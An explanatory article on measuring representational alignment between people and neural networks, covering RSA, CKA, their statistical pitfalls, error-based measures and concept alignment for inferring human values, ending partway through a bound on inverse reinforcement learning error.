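# Comparing human and machine representations to align AI with human values and detect bias

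## What does it mean for a model to represent things as people do?

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a neural network, treat the same things as similar and different. If a person thinks of a dolphin as more like a whale than like a submarine, and a network's internal states for pictures of the three show the same pattern, their representations agree on that comparison. Researchers combine many such comparisons into a score. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all do this but use many different names for it, so *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys the work largely to give the three fields a common vocabulary.

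Comparing how people and AI models represent things might help with value alignment and with detecting social bias. Value alignment means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values. A model that categorizes things as people do might need less instruction to learn what they care about. Social bias is an association or treatment that disadvantages or stereotypes a group of people. It might show in a model's internal representations even when its answers appear unbiased. Making the comparison is harder than it sounds, and both uses depend on it.

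### Why nobody compares the numbers directly

A representation is the internal state a system forms in response to an input. In a neural network, this is usually a list of numbers, the activation values of the units in one layer. For a single photograph, the last hidden layer of the image classifier AlexNet produces 4,096 numbers, while that of ResNet, a later classifier, produces 2,048. In a person, the state is a pattern of activity across a vast number of neurons, and no instrument records all of it. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, add that brain recordings do not yet allow anyone to infer a person's psychological representations.

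Even with better instruments, comparing two lists entry by entry requires knowing which entry in one matches which entry in the other, and there may be no such pairing. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) doubts that neurons can be matched one to one even between the same brain region in two members of one species. He compares this to fingerprints, which differ from person to person although everyone's fingers do the same job.

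The same problem arises with artificial networks. Suppose one network codes a cat as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 1), and a second network codes the cat as (0, 1) and the car as (1, 0). The codes differ in every entry, but both keep the cat and the car equally far apart, and a later layer could use either equally well. The networks differ only in which unit represents which object, and that can depend only on the random numbers that training started from.

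### Asking for similarities instead

Researchers can get around this problem by comparing relations between items instead of the individual numbers. Peterson and colleagues base their method on the mathematical fact that every way of assigning similarities to pairs of items corresponds to some implicit representation of those items. So a researcher who cannot see how a person represents a zebra can still ask that person how similar a zebra is to a horse. The answer is a similarity judgment, a rating by a person or a model of how alike two items are, which researchers use to infer how the person or model represents them.

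The simplest way to collect such judgments is to ask people to rate pairs of items. Peterson and colleagues took 120 photographs in each of six domains (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set) and had online workers rate the similarity of each pair within a domain from 0, "not similar at all", to 10, "very similar". Each domain had 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. They averaged the ten ratings to produce one similarity matrix per domain, a table of the similarity between every pair of items.

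People use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Odd-one-out choices avoid this problem. The participant sees three items, such as a zebra, a horse and a toaster, and picks the one that does not belong. Picking the toaster implies that the zebra and horse are the most similar pair. If the experimenter varies the third item, the share of trials in which people leave the zebra and horse together measures how similar those two are. The largest collection that Sucholutsky and colleagues describe in detail, by Hebart and colleagues in 2020, holds 1.46 million choices over 1,854 kinds of object, but covers only about one in 700 of the possible triplets. Hebart and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that places each object along 49 interpretable dimensions, from which they could predict people's individual choices.

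Researchers can measure how similar two items are in a model's representations in two ways. If they have access to the network's activations, they can compute the similarity from the two items' lists of numbers, for instance by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products (the inner product). They can also ask the model, as they would ask a person. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, give the example of showing a GPT model the codes for two colors and requesting a similarity between 0 and 1. The sample answer for a red and a purple is 0.3. They compared such ratings with human ones for colors and five other kinds of sensation, including pitch and taste. Asking works even when outsiders can't access a model's internals, but it is just as indirect as asking a person.

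### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the comparison of such tables into a general procedure, usually called RSA. The researcher presents the same items to both systems, builds a matrix for each, and correlates the entries of the two matrices. Neuroscientists tend to fill the matrix with dissimilarities, commonly one minus the correlation between two activity patterns, which is 0 for patterns that match perfectly, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. Whether it holds similarities or dissimilarities, the matrix captures which distinctions a representation emphasizes and which it plays down, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) put it in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*.

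A small example with invented numbers shows the whole procedure. Take four actions:

- A: steal a quarter
- B: refuse to pay a taxi
- C: pay for coffee
- D: ask police for directions

Four items make six pairs. Suppose people rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 100, and a model gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank | Difference in rank |
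|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 80 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| AC | 20 | 4 | 0.70 | 2 | 2 |
| AD | 10 | 6 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| BC | 40 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| BD | 15 | 5 | 0.10 | 6 | 1 |
| CD | 50 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |

The matrices would also contain each action's similarity to itself, and each pair a second time in reverse order. RSA drops both, since they add no information. The remaining entries go into a correlation. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, so it does not matter that people answered on one scale and the model on another. With six pairs and rank differences *d*, it comes to

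$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.43$$

On this scale, 1 means identical ordering, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed ordering, so people and the model agree somewhat. The table shows where they differ. People put stealing a quarter next to cheating a taxi driver because both are wrong, while the model puts cheating the driver next to paying for coffee because both involve payment.

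Odd-one-out choices would show the same difference. Given A, B and C, people would pick the coffee, while the model would pick the theft. People and the model would agree on only one of the four possible triplets, A, B and D, where both would pick asking for directions.

Kriegeskorte describes randomization tests for checking whether a correlation of 0.43 could arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the item labels in one matrix, recomputes the correlation, and counts how often it is at least as high as with the true labels. Four labels have 24 possible orders, and four of these, including the true one, give 0.43 or more. A correlation this high would therefore arise by chance one time in six, so an example this small could not establish any agreement. Real studies use dozens or hundreds of items partly for this reason.

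The choice of correlation matters as well. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the actual values follow a straight line, is only 0.11 for these numbers.

### Centered kernel alignment

The other measure that turns up constantly is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. A kernel is a function giving the similarity of any two items, from which a learner generalizes from known items to new ones. Applying a kernel to every pair of *n* items produces a similarity matrix, *K* for the first system and *L* for the second. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA to the comparison of neural networks in this form:

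$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{h(K,L)}{\sqrt{h(K,K)}\,\sqrt{h(L,L)}}, \qquad h(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

Here *h* is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. The matrix *H* centers the tables, which removes the average level of each row and column. The trace (tr) then multiplies the two centered tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator removes differences in overall scale. The result runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables.

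When the kernel is the plain inner product, the formula works directly on the activations. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two systems' activations, one row per item, with each column centered. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars with the subscript *F* mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

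Researchers use CKA mainly to compare activations, whether from two layers of one network, two different networks, or a network and a brain recording. When the human data are ratings, they more often use RSA, correlating the matrices as in the example above. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that under certain conditions linear CKA is equivalent to a "whitened" version of RSA, which corrects for statistical dependence between the entries of a matrix.

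Several earlier measures of similarity gave the same score after any reversible linear change to a representation, such as stretching or shearing it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are items, any such measure gives practically every representation the same score, which makes it useless for wide layers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotations, reordered units and changes of overall scale, but its score changes when one direction in the space grows relative to the others. In their tests, CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, where the earlier measures failed.

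If each action's similarity to itself is set to 1, CKA for the four actions is 0.68. About four fifths of the numerator comes from those self-similarities, which are the same for any two systems. Sucholutsky and colleagues list three ways of estimating HSIC, one of which leaves the self-similarities out of the final sum and lowers the score to 0.34. The same two tables have now produced scores of 0.43, 0.11, 0.68 and 0.34, which is a first reason to question how far such scores can be trusted.

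### Measuring alignment and increasing it

The comparisons described so far leave both systems unchanged. Researchers may also change one system to raise the score, so reports of "human-aligned" representations are easy to misread unless the reader knows whether alignment was only measured or also increased. Sucholutsky and colleagues distinguish measuring alignment from increasing it, and place a third activity, "bridging", between them. In bridging, researchers map two systems into a shared space to compare or pool them.

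Peterson and colleagues measured first. For the best of their networks, an image classifier called VGG, the untouched activations explained 58% of the variance in people's similarity judgments for animals and 19% for furniture. Then they raised the fit. They left the network alone and gave each of its thousands of features a weight, so that the similarity of images *i* and *j* became

$$s_{ij}=\sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

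where *f* is the value of feature *k* for an image and *w* its weight. They chose the weights that best reproduced the human ratings, with a penalty on large weights, and tested them on pairs that they had held back. The explained variance rose to 84% for animals and 67% for furniture, about as high as the agreement among the human raters themselves would allow.

Some of the gain came from overlap between the training and test images. The test pairs were new, but their photographs had often appeared in training pairs. When Peterson and colleagues kept every test photograph out of training, the figures fell to 74% and 35%. Weights learned in a single domain also generalized poorly. Those fitted to fruit explained 14% of the variance for animals, far less than the original network explained without the learned weights. Weights fitted to five domains together did better, explaining between 53%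 and 63% of the variance in the sixth.

Reweighting leaves the network's own parameters frozen, so it is a milder intervention than fine-tuning, which changes them. In both cases, the later score also reflects the human judgments used to adjust the network, so it is no longer evidence of what the network had learned without them.

### Behavior, values and bias

Behavioral alignment is agreement between the outputs of two systems, and it can exist without representational alignment. Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by quite different procedures. A difference in behavior supports a safer inference, that either the systems' representations differ or the step from representation to output does.

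Value alignment is a separate goal that concerns how a system acts. Developers mostly pursue it by working on behavior, for example by having people rate a model's answers and training the model toward the answers they prefer. The survey leaves open the possibility that representational alignment could help. In the four-action example, a model could learn to call the theft and the unpaid taxi ride wrong while still representing the taxi ride as similar to the coffee. Its verdicts would then match people's even though its representations did not. Whether this mismatch is a concern depends on how the model judges actions people haven't asked it about.

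"Bias" also has two meanings in this literature. A processing bias is a tendency to rely on some features of the input more than others, whether or not social groups are involved. For example, a model might sort actions by payment when it could also have used wrongness, or recognize objects more by texture than by shape. A social bias concerns social groups. A model would have one in its representations if it placed stealing a quarter closer to names common in one ethnic group than to names common in another. A processing bias can contribute to a social bias, for instance when a model judging job applicants relies on a feature correlated with sex or race, but finding a processing bias does not establish that the model has a social one.

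All of these comparisons need a reference population, the people whose judgments the model is compared with. Peterson and colleagues used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and averaged ten ratings per pair, which removed whatever the workers disagreed about. That seems harmless for photographs of furniture, but less obviously so for moral judgments.

### Where the method comes from

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed the central idea, second-order isomorphism, which requires the relations among representations to match the relations among the objects they represent. The inner state for a square can have any form, as long as it is closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a circle. A first-order account would instead require each representation to resemble its object, so something in the head would have to be square when a person thinks of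 a square. *Renewing the respect for similarity* points out that this only postpones the problem, since something would still have to make sense of the inner square.

Psychologists had used the idea on people for decades before Laakso and Cottrell applied it to artificial networks in 2000, correlating the dissimilarity structures of their hidden units. In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini developed it into a framework for relating brain measurements, behavior and computer models. In an early application, Kriegeskorte and other colleagues compared single-cell recordings from two monkeys with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. The monkey and human dissimilarity matrices correlated, even though the 674 monkey cells could not be paired with the 316 small volumes of human brain tissue. According to Kriegeskorte, several computer models of vision that the team tried did not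 account well for the pattern. In a 2018 journal article, Peterson and colleagues applied the classic rating experiment to deep networks.

The survey by Sucholutsky and colleagues followed as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025. It breaks a typical study into five choices, any of which can change the result: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the embeddings and the function that produces the score. The embeddings are an optional step that converts the measurements into a form that can be compared. The example above used four actions as the data, a group of people and a model as the systems, a set of similarities from each as the measurements, no embeddings, and Spearman's correlation as the function.

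The field has grown quickly since the preprint. The organizers of the *Representational Alignment (Re-Align)* workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, counted 303 papers on the subject among the conference's submissions for 2024, 443 for 2025 and 688 for 2026, an average rise of 51% a year. Their first two workshops focused on how to compare representations, and the 2026 workshop turned to what researchers can conclude when two systems agree.

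## How far can a similarity score be trusted?

A high score shows that two systems place similar distances between the items in one particular set. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for instance that a model groups actions by wrongness, as people do. A high score alone does not justify that conclusion, and a low score does not rule it out.

### Different features, same distances

If every wrong action in a test set also happens to involve violence, a model that represents only violence would produce much the same similarity matrix as people thinking about wrongness, and would get a high RSA score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

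Their simplest demonstration uses two dimensions. Birds and bicycles form two clusters, centered on (1, 8) and (8, 1). One system measures similarity by the straight-line distance between points, the other by the angle between them at the origin. The two centers are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity matrices correlate strongly. In a second dataset, dogs and airplanes form clusters centered on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centers are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero. Neither system has changed, but now only the first separates the clusters, and the correlation is low.

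The effect also appears in full-sized networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained one copy of the image classifier VGG-16 normally, on photographs from ten categories. For a second copy, they added a single pixel to each photograph, in a position that identified its category. They chose the ten positions so that categories closer together in the normal network's representations also had pixels closer together. The second copy learned to use only the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and near chance without it. Yet on images containing the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances.

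They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps to recognize objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the monkey data as well as a conventionally trained network did.

In their last experiment, which used human brain data, Dujmović and colleagues positioned the pixels by hand from the category tree alone, with animate things near each other, faces nearer still, and so on. The pixel network again matched the brain data as well as the conventional network did. A high score therefore doesn't require pixels fitted to a researcher's matrix, which would not occur in nature. Color, texture or any other property that happens to follow the category tree could produce one.

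RSA's defenders have two replies. The philosophical reply is that if a representation is simply a pattern of similarities, then two systems with the same pattern represent the items alike, whatever features produced it. That position is coherent, but it doesn't address the dogs and airplanes example, where the agreement vanished when the items changed. The second reply is statistical. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* offers methods for generalizing from the tested items to the population they came from. These methods guard against chance results from the particular items sampled, but they can't correct for a confound present throughout the population.

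Dujmović and colleagues showed that confounds could have produced published results, though they concede they have not shown that this happened in any particular case. They also showed that no existing statistical method fully removes confounds when the items are natural images and the relevant features are unknown. This matters for value alignment because the aim is to predict how a model will treat actions outside the test set, and a model that tracks violence will treat fraud differently from one that tracks wrongness.

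### Features that matter but barely register

A network can depend on a feature that accounts for very little of its activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to report two features separately. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, as tests on new lists confirmed. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to a follow-up, *Representation biases*, by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025).

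A short calculation shows what a ratio of ten to one does to RSA. Squared distances add up feature by feature, so the squared distance between two items is proportional to

$$d^2 = 10E + H$$

where *E* is 1 if the items differ on the easy feature and 0 if they do not, and *H* is the same for the hard feature. If the two features are independent and each divides the items evenly, the resulting matrix correlates at 10/√101, or 0.995, with that of a network that computes only the easy feature. Its correlation with a network that computes only the hard feature is 1/√101, or 0.10. So a network that lacked the hard feature altogether would look like a nearly perfect match.

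Real networks are messier, but the experiments showed the same pattern. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. This is also a reason to be careful with low scores. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026) points out that single units may help represent several features at once, which can also hide what two networks have in common.

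Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the representation, and training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. A feature present in 10% of the training data also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of it. Hard features can be computed in several ways that produce different patterns of activity, so two networks that solve the same problem may still have different representations.

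By analogy, a moral consideration that is rare in training text, such as whether someone was competent to consent, might decide a model's verdict while hardly affecting its similarity matrix. No standard correction would fix this, because the direction of the imbalance varies between networks. On the same images of colored, textured shapes, plain convolutional networks represented color most strongly, while ResNets favored shape.

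### Ceilings and fitted scores

People disagree, so no model can predict every human answer. A noise ceiling estimates the best score that this disagreement allows. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) computed one for the large set of odd-one-out choices collected by Hebart and colleagues. Thirty participants had judged the same 1,000 triplets. For each triplet, Avitan and Golan predicted each participant's choice from the majority vote of the other 29. The predictions were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that scores 67% is therefore doing about as well as anyone could expect.

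Reaching the ceiling means that the data leave no measurable room for improvement. The pixel networks reached it too. Lampinen and colleagues add in *Representation biases* that a ceiling based on how well individuals predict each other counts everything they do not share as noise, though some of it may be a computation that they all perform but represent in incompatible ways. In the paper's simulations, a network trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard ones better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. The easy-feature network would therefore have exceeded the ceiling, though it could do none of the hard tasks.

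Fitting creates another problem. Peterson and colleagues gave each feature of a network one adjustable weight. The more flexible method that Avitan and Golan examined also lets every feature mix with every other:

$$S = (XW)(XW)^{\mathsf T}$$

Here *X* holds the activations, *W* is a square matrix of adjustable numbers, and *S* is the similarity matrix meant to reproduce human choices. For a layer of 2,048 units, *W* has about 4.2 million entries. After *W* was fitted, several of the twenty vision models came close to the noise ceiling, and no model did significantly better than all the others.

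Avitan and Golan tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one in a setting where they knew the answer. They fitted twenty models to 4.5 million human judgments and adjusted each model's randomness so that its answers varied as much as people's do. Then they used one model in place of the human population to generate artificial choices. They refitted all twenty models to these choices, including the one that had generated them, starting from each model's original activations. If the method works, the source model should predict new choices best. They ran 600 of these simulations for each dataset size.

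| Artificial choices used for fitting | Candidate models | How often the source model won |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 20 | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | 20 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | Under 80% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | About 70% |

With twenty candidates, guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method does better than chance. But 100,000 judgments is typical for a small experiment, and at that size the method picked the wrong model more often than the right one. The errors were also systematic. The method repeatedly picked one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, when other models had generated the data. The hardest models to identify tended to be those whose similarity structure had to change most to fit the human judgments. Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters did not help.

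Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but worsened predictions. Fitting freely therefore makes sense for a tool meant to predict human similarity judgments, but researchers who want to know which model already represents things as people do should look first at the scores before fitting. Avitan and Golan also point out that the true source was always among the candidates in their test, which made it easier to identify. In a real study, the source is the human mind, which is not one of the candidates.

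### The measure, the layer and the items

For its 2026 challenge, Re-Align invited teams to push similarity scores up or down. The blue team had to pick 20 vision models from a fixed list so that their representations agreed as much as possible. The red team had to pick 1,000 images on which the models agreed as little as possible. Both tasks used CKA as the score. The organizers received seven submissions, which followed 81 blue and 90 red attempts.

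One might expect the red team to look for bizarre images. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used dogs. Its reasoning starts by splitting the activations into category averages *M* and each image's deviation *D* from the average of its category. The centered similarity table that goes into CKA is then

$$H(M+D)(M+D)^{\mathsf T}H$$

If the images include dogs, cars and furniture, the part that comes from *M* dominates. Any competent classifier separates those categories, so the models agree. If all the images come from one category, such as dogs, the rows of *M* are identical and centering turns them into zeros. That leaves only *D*, which describes how each model arranges one dog relative to another, and the models differ in that arrangement. Average CKA across the models fell to about 0.45 on the dog images, compared with about 0.61 on the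 images in the lowest-ranked entry on the published list.

On the blue side, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* won with an average CKA of 0.759, against 0.556 for the baseline. A collection of small convolutional networks agreed most, though the entrants had expected vision transformers to. The entrants suspect that networks with little capacity have few ways to solve the task and so end up alike. The score also depends on the images. In another entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, one set of twenty models scored 0.96 on images from ten easily distinguished classes and 0.68 in the official evaluation.

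*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual items. Agreement about categories is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a model separates assaults from weather reports, and a mixed test set can measure that. A developer who wants to know whether the model grades assaults as people do needs a test set made up only of assaults.

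CKA also has a problem that has nothing to do with content. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that completely unrelated representations get a positive score, which rises with the number of units and falls with the number of items. For two layers of *d* units filled with independent random noise, and *n* items, the expected values of the terms in the formula give a CKA of about

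$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can give a high similarity score to unrelated representations when there are few items relative to units. Two unrelated sets of random activations, each with 1,000 units, score about 0.5 on 1,000 items and about 0.09 on 10,000 items. The inflation is usually smaller for trained networks because their activations are less evenly spread than random noise, but a raw CKA of 0.5 is still hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated representations would score under the same conditions.

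Reporting only the best-matching layers also inflates scores. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers to compare, so many compute every combination and report the highest score. Two networks with 50 layers each offer 2,500 combinations, and the highest of 2,500 chance scores will be well above the average one. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by extending the shuffling test described earlier. They shuffle the items in one system, repeat the entire search for the best layers, and do this many times to see how high the top score gets by chance. They applied the correction to the popular claim that networks converge on a shared representation as they grow, and it removed most of the convergence in overall structure. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text still matched in which items are close neighbors.

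Even without such inflation, two legitimate measures can favor different models. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that each measure identifies a different mechanism as the shared one, and that the method provides no way to tell which mechanism matters for recognizing objects.

### Comparing mistakes instead

Another option is to compare the systems' behavior instead of their internal representations. Mistakes are more informative here than correct answers, because two systems can be wrong in different ways but must agree when both are right. Error consistency, an established measure, shows whether two systems go wrong on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict. But as Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, it treats mistaking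 bears for cats the same as mistaking bears for books.

Their first alternative, misclassification agreement, looks only at the items that both systems get wrong:

$$\mathrm{MA}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of these items on which both give the same wrong answer. The chance rate *p<sub>e</sub>* is calculated by multiplying the two systems' rates of giving each answer on these items, then adding up the products. Suppose a person and a model both misclassify 40 images and agree on the wrong label for 22 of them, when they would agree on 10 by chance. Then MA is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.40. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a 2026 comparison of human and machine errors, has since adopted the measure.

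Their other measure, class-level error similarity, does not require both systems to have seen the same images. For each true class *i*, it turns each system's wrong answers into a probability distribution π<sub>i</sub>, after adding 0.5 to every count so that none is zero. It then compares the distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when they are identical:

$$\mathrm{CLES}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_i^A,\pi_i^B)}$$

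The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of errors the two systems made on class *i*. Because these are raw counts, a larger test set lowers the score even if the pattern of errors stays the same, so comparisons between datasets of different sizes need care.

Xu and colleagues checked both measures against CKA and two comparisons of the models' confidence in their answers, using distorted images, difficult natural photographs and videos of people cooking. They describe the average rank correlations within a dataset as "strong, or very strong". The correlations were lower when the datasets were pooled.

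That is encouraging for comparing one model with another, but it doesn't yet justify using errors to infer how closely a model's representations match people's. All of these correlations came from pairs of models, because the study had no internal data for humans. The study also used CKA as the gold standard, despite the faults described above. When Xu and colleagues compared errors alone, people and models were generally less aligned with each other than pairs of people or pairs of models were. Both error measures also become unreliable when accuracy is nearly perfect, because there are few mistakes to compare. For moral questions, someone also has to decide which answers count as mistakes.

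### What a careful study would check

Researchers should at least test a similarity score on held-out items. The items themselves need to be new, not just the pairs, as the results of Peterson and colleagues showed. Researchers should also choose the layer using one set of items and report the score on another.

New items from the same source will contain the same confounds, however, so testing on them won't rule out a model that relies on the pixel. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, recommend manipulating the items to break the confound. In the four-action example from the previous section, payment and wrongness overlapped. A better set would include both wrong and harmless actions, each with and without payment. Avitan and Golan suggest going further and choosing items on which the candidate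 models make different predictions, since items on which the models all agree cannot distinguish them.

Several measures are better than one, provided that they capture different things. Comparing a measure of overall structure and a measure of close neighbors, each with its own shuffled baseline, would show whether a result depends on the broad categories. If the study involves fitting, a recovery simulation with the same candidates and number of judgments shows whether the method can reliably identify the correct candidate.

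None of this establishes that the model uses the information the score reflects. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, the standard measures cannot distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks whose combined output merely looks the same. Intervening on a representation comes closer to showing what the model uses. Lampinen and colleagues took the representation their network formed when a feature was present, subtracted the one it formed when the feature was absent, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference for every test item. This reversed the network's report of that feature on every item without affecting its report of the other feature, unless the change was extreme. The intervention worked for both the easy and the hard feature, and the hard one needed a smaller change even though it accounted for so little of the variance.

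A study of values could do the same with wrongness by moving an action's representation along the supposed direction of wrongness. If the model's verdict changes but its answer about whether money was exchanged does not, the model is using something that at least behaves like wrongness. Researchers can't do this to the people who supplied the ratings, so they have to rely on well-chosen items for the human side of the comparison.

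## Why might shared representations help a machine learn what people value?

What people value depends on the concepts they use. An adult and a young child may both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about who got more. If someone pours equal amounts into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, young children believe the tall glass holds more, even though they watched the pouring. They do not yet have the concept of volume. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Concept Alignment* to argue that people and machines need to share concepts, which they call concept alignment, before they can share values.

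Machines can go wrong in a similar way. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training photographs. They also cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. They attribute the death to the system having no concept of someone crossing away from a crosswalk. If a car does not classify someone as a pedestrian, a rule against hitting pedestrians does not protect that person.

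Two systems can use the same words without sharing the same concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing toward a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and nothing the speaker does would settle which. Rane and colleagues think the same doubt applies to a chatbot's English. They prefer to compare the structure of concepts instead of the words, but caution that similar representations only suggest that a model uses concepts as people do.

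### Inferring values from behavior

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, puts the argument in mathematical form. It gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy intersection. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them, but more likely they haven't noticed the lane.

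The observer's task is known as inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's goals from their behavior. The goals take the form of a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. After watching a sequence of actions ζ, the observer updates its beliefs about *R* by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)$$

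To work out how likely the actions are under each possible *R*, standard methods assume that the person plans well, apart from some random error, and plans with an accurate picture of the task. But people have limited attention and often leave details out. Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture a construal, written *T̃*, and have the observer infer it together with the reward:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

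The main example is Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a family bakery to a fast-food franchise, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realize the building is unlocked, she will settle for the franchise.

Some invented numbers show how much the construal can matter. Suppose an observer watches Alice buy coffee in three neighborhoods, each with a branch of the bakery and a branch of the fast-food place. In two of them the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food place. In the third the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. Assume that she picks the place she likes less 5% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and always buys fast food when she thinks she can't reach the bakery.

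| Alice prefers | Does she notice unlocked buildings? | Chance of choosing fast food, bakery in courtyard | Chance of choosing the bakery, bakery on street | Chance of all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0024 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0451 |
| Bakery | No | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fast food | No | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose two observers see the same three choices. A standard observer, which considers only the first two rows, ends up 95% sure that Alice prefers fast food if it starts with no opinion about her tastes. An observer that starts with all four rows equally likely ends up 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

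But the second observer's success depends on its starting assumptions. If it had begun 99% sure that Alice notices unlocked buildings, it would have given the bakery only a 21% chance. And if it had never seen the third neighborhood, the last two rows would have fitted her behavior equally well. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a more general result. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner cannot recover both a person's reward function and a model of the person's behavior from one dataset merely by favoring the simplest combination of the two.

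So joint inference needs another source of information about how people see the task, and similarity judgments might provide it. If Alice rates locked and unlocked buildings as practically identical, she probably isn't planning routes through the unlocked ones.

### How large the error could be

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the harm from ignoring construals. Let *V* be the total reward that a learner earns in the real task, once with a policy that allows for the person's construal and once with a policy that does not. Then

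$$\left|V_{\text{construal}}-V_{\text{standard}}\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\left\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\rVert_1$$

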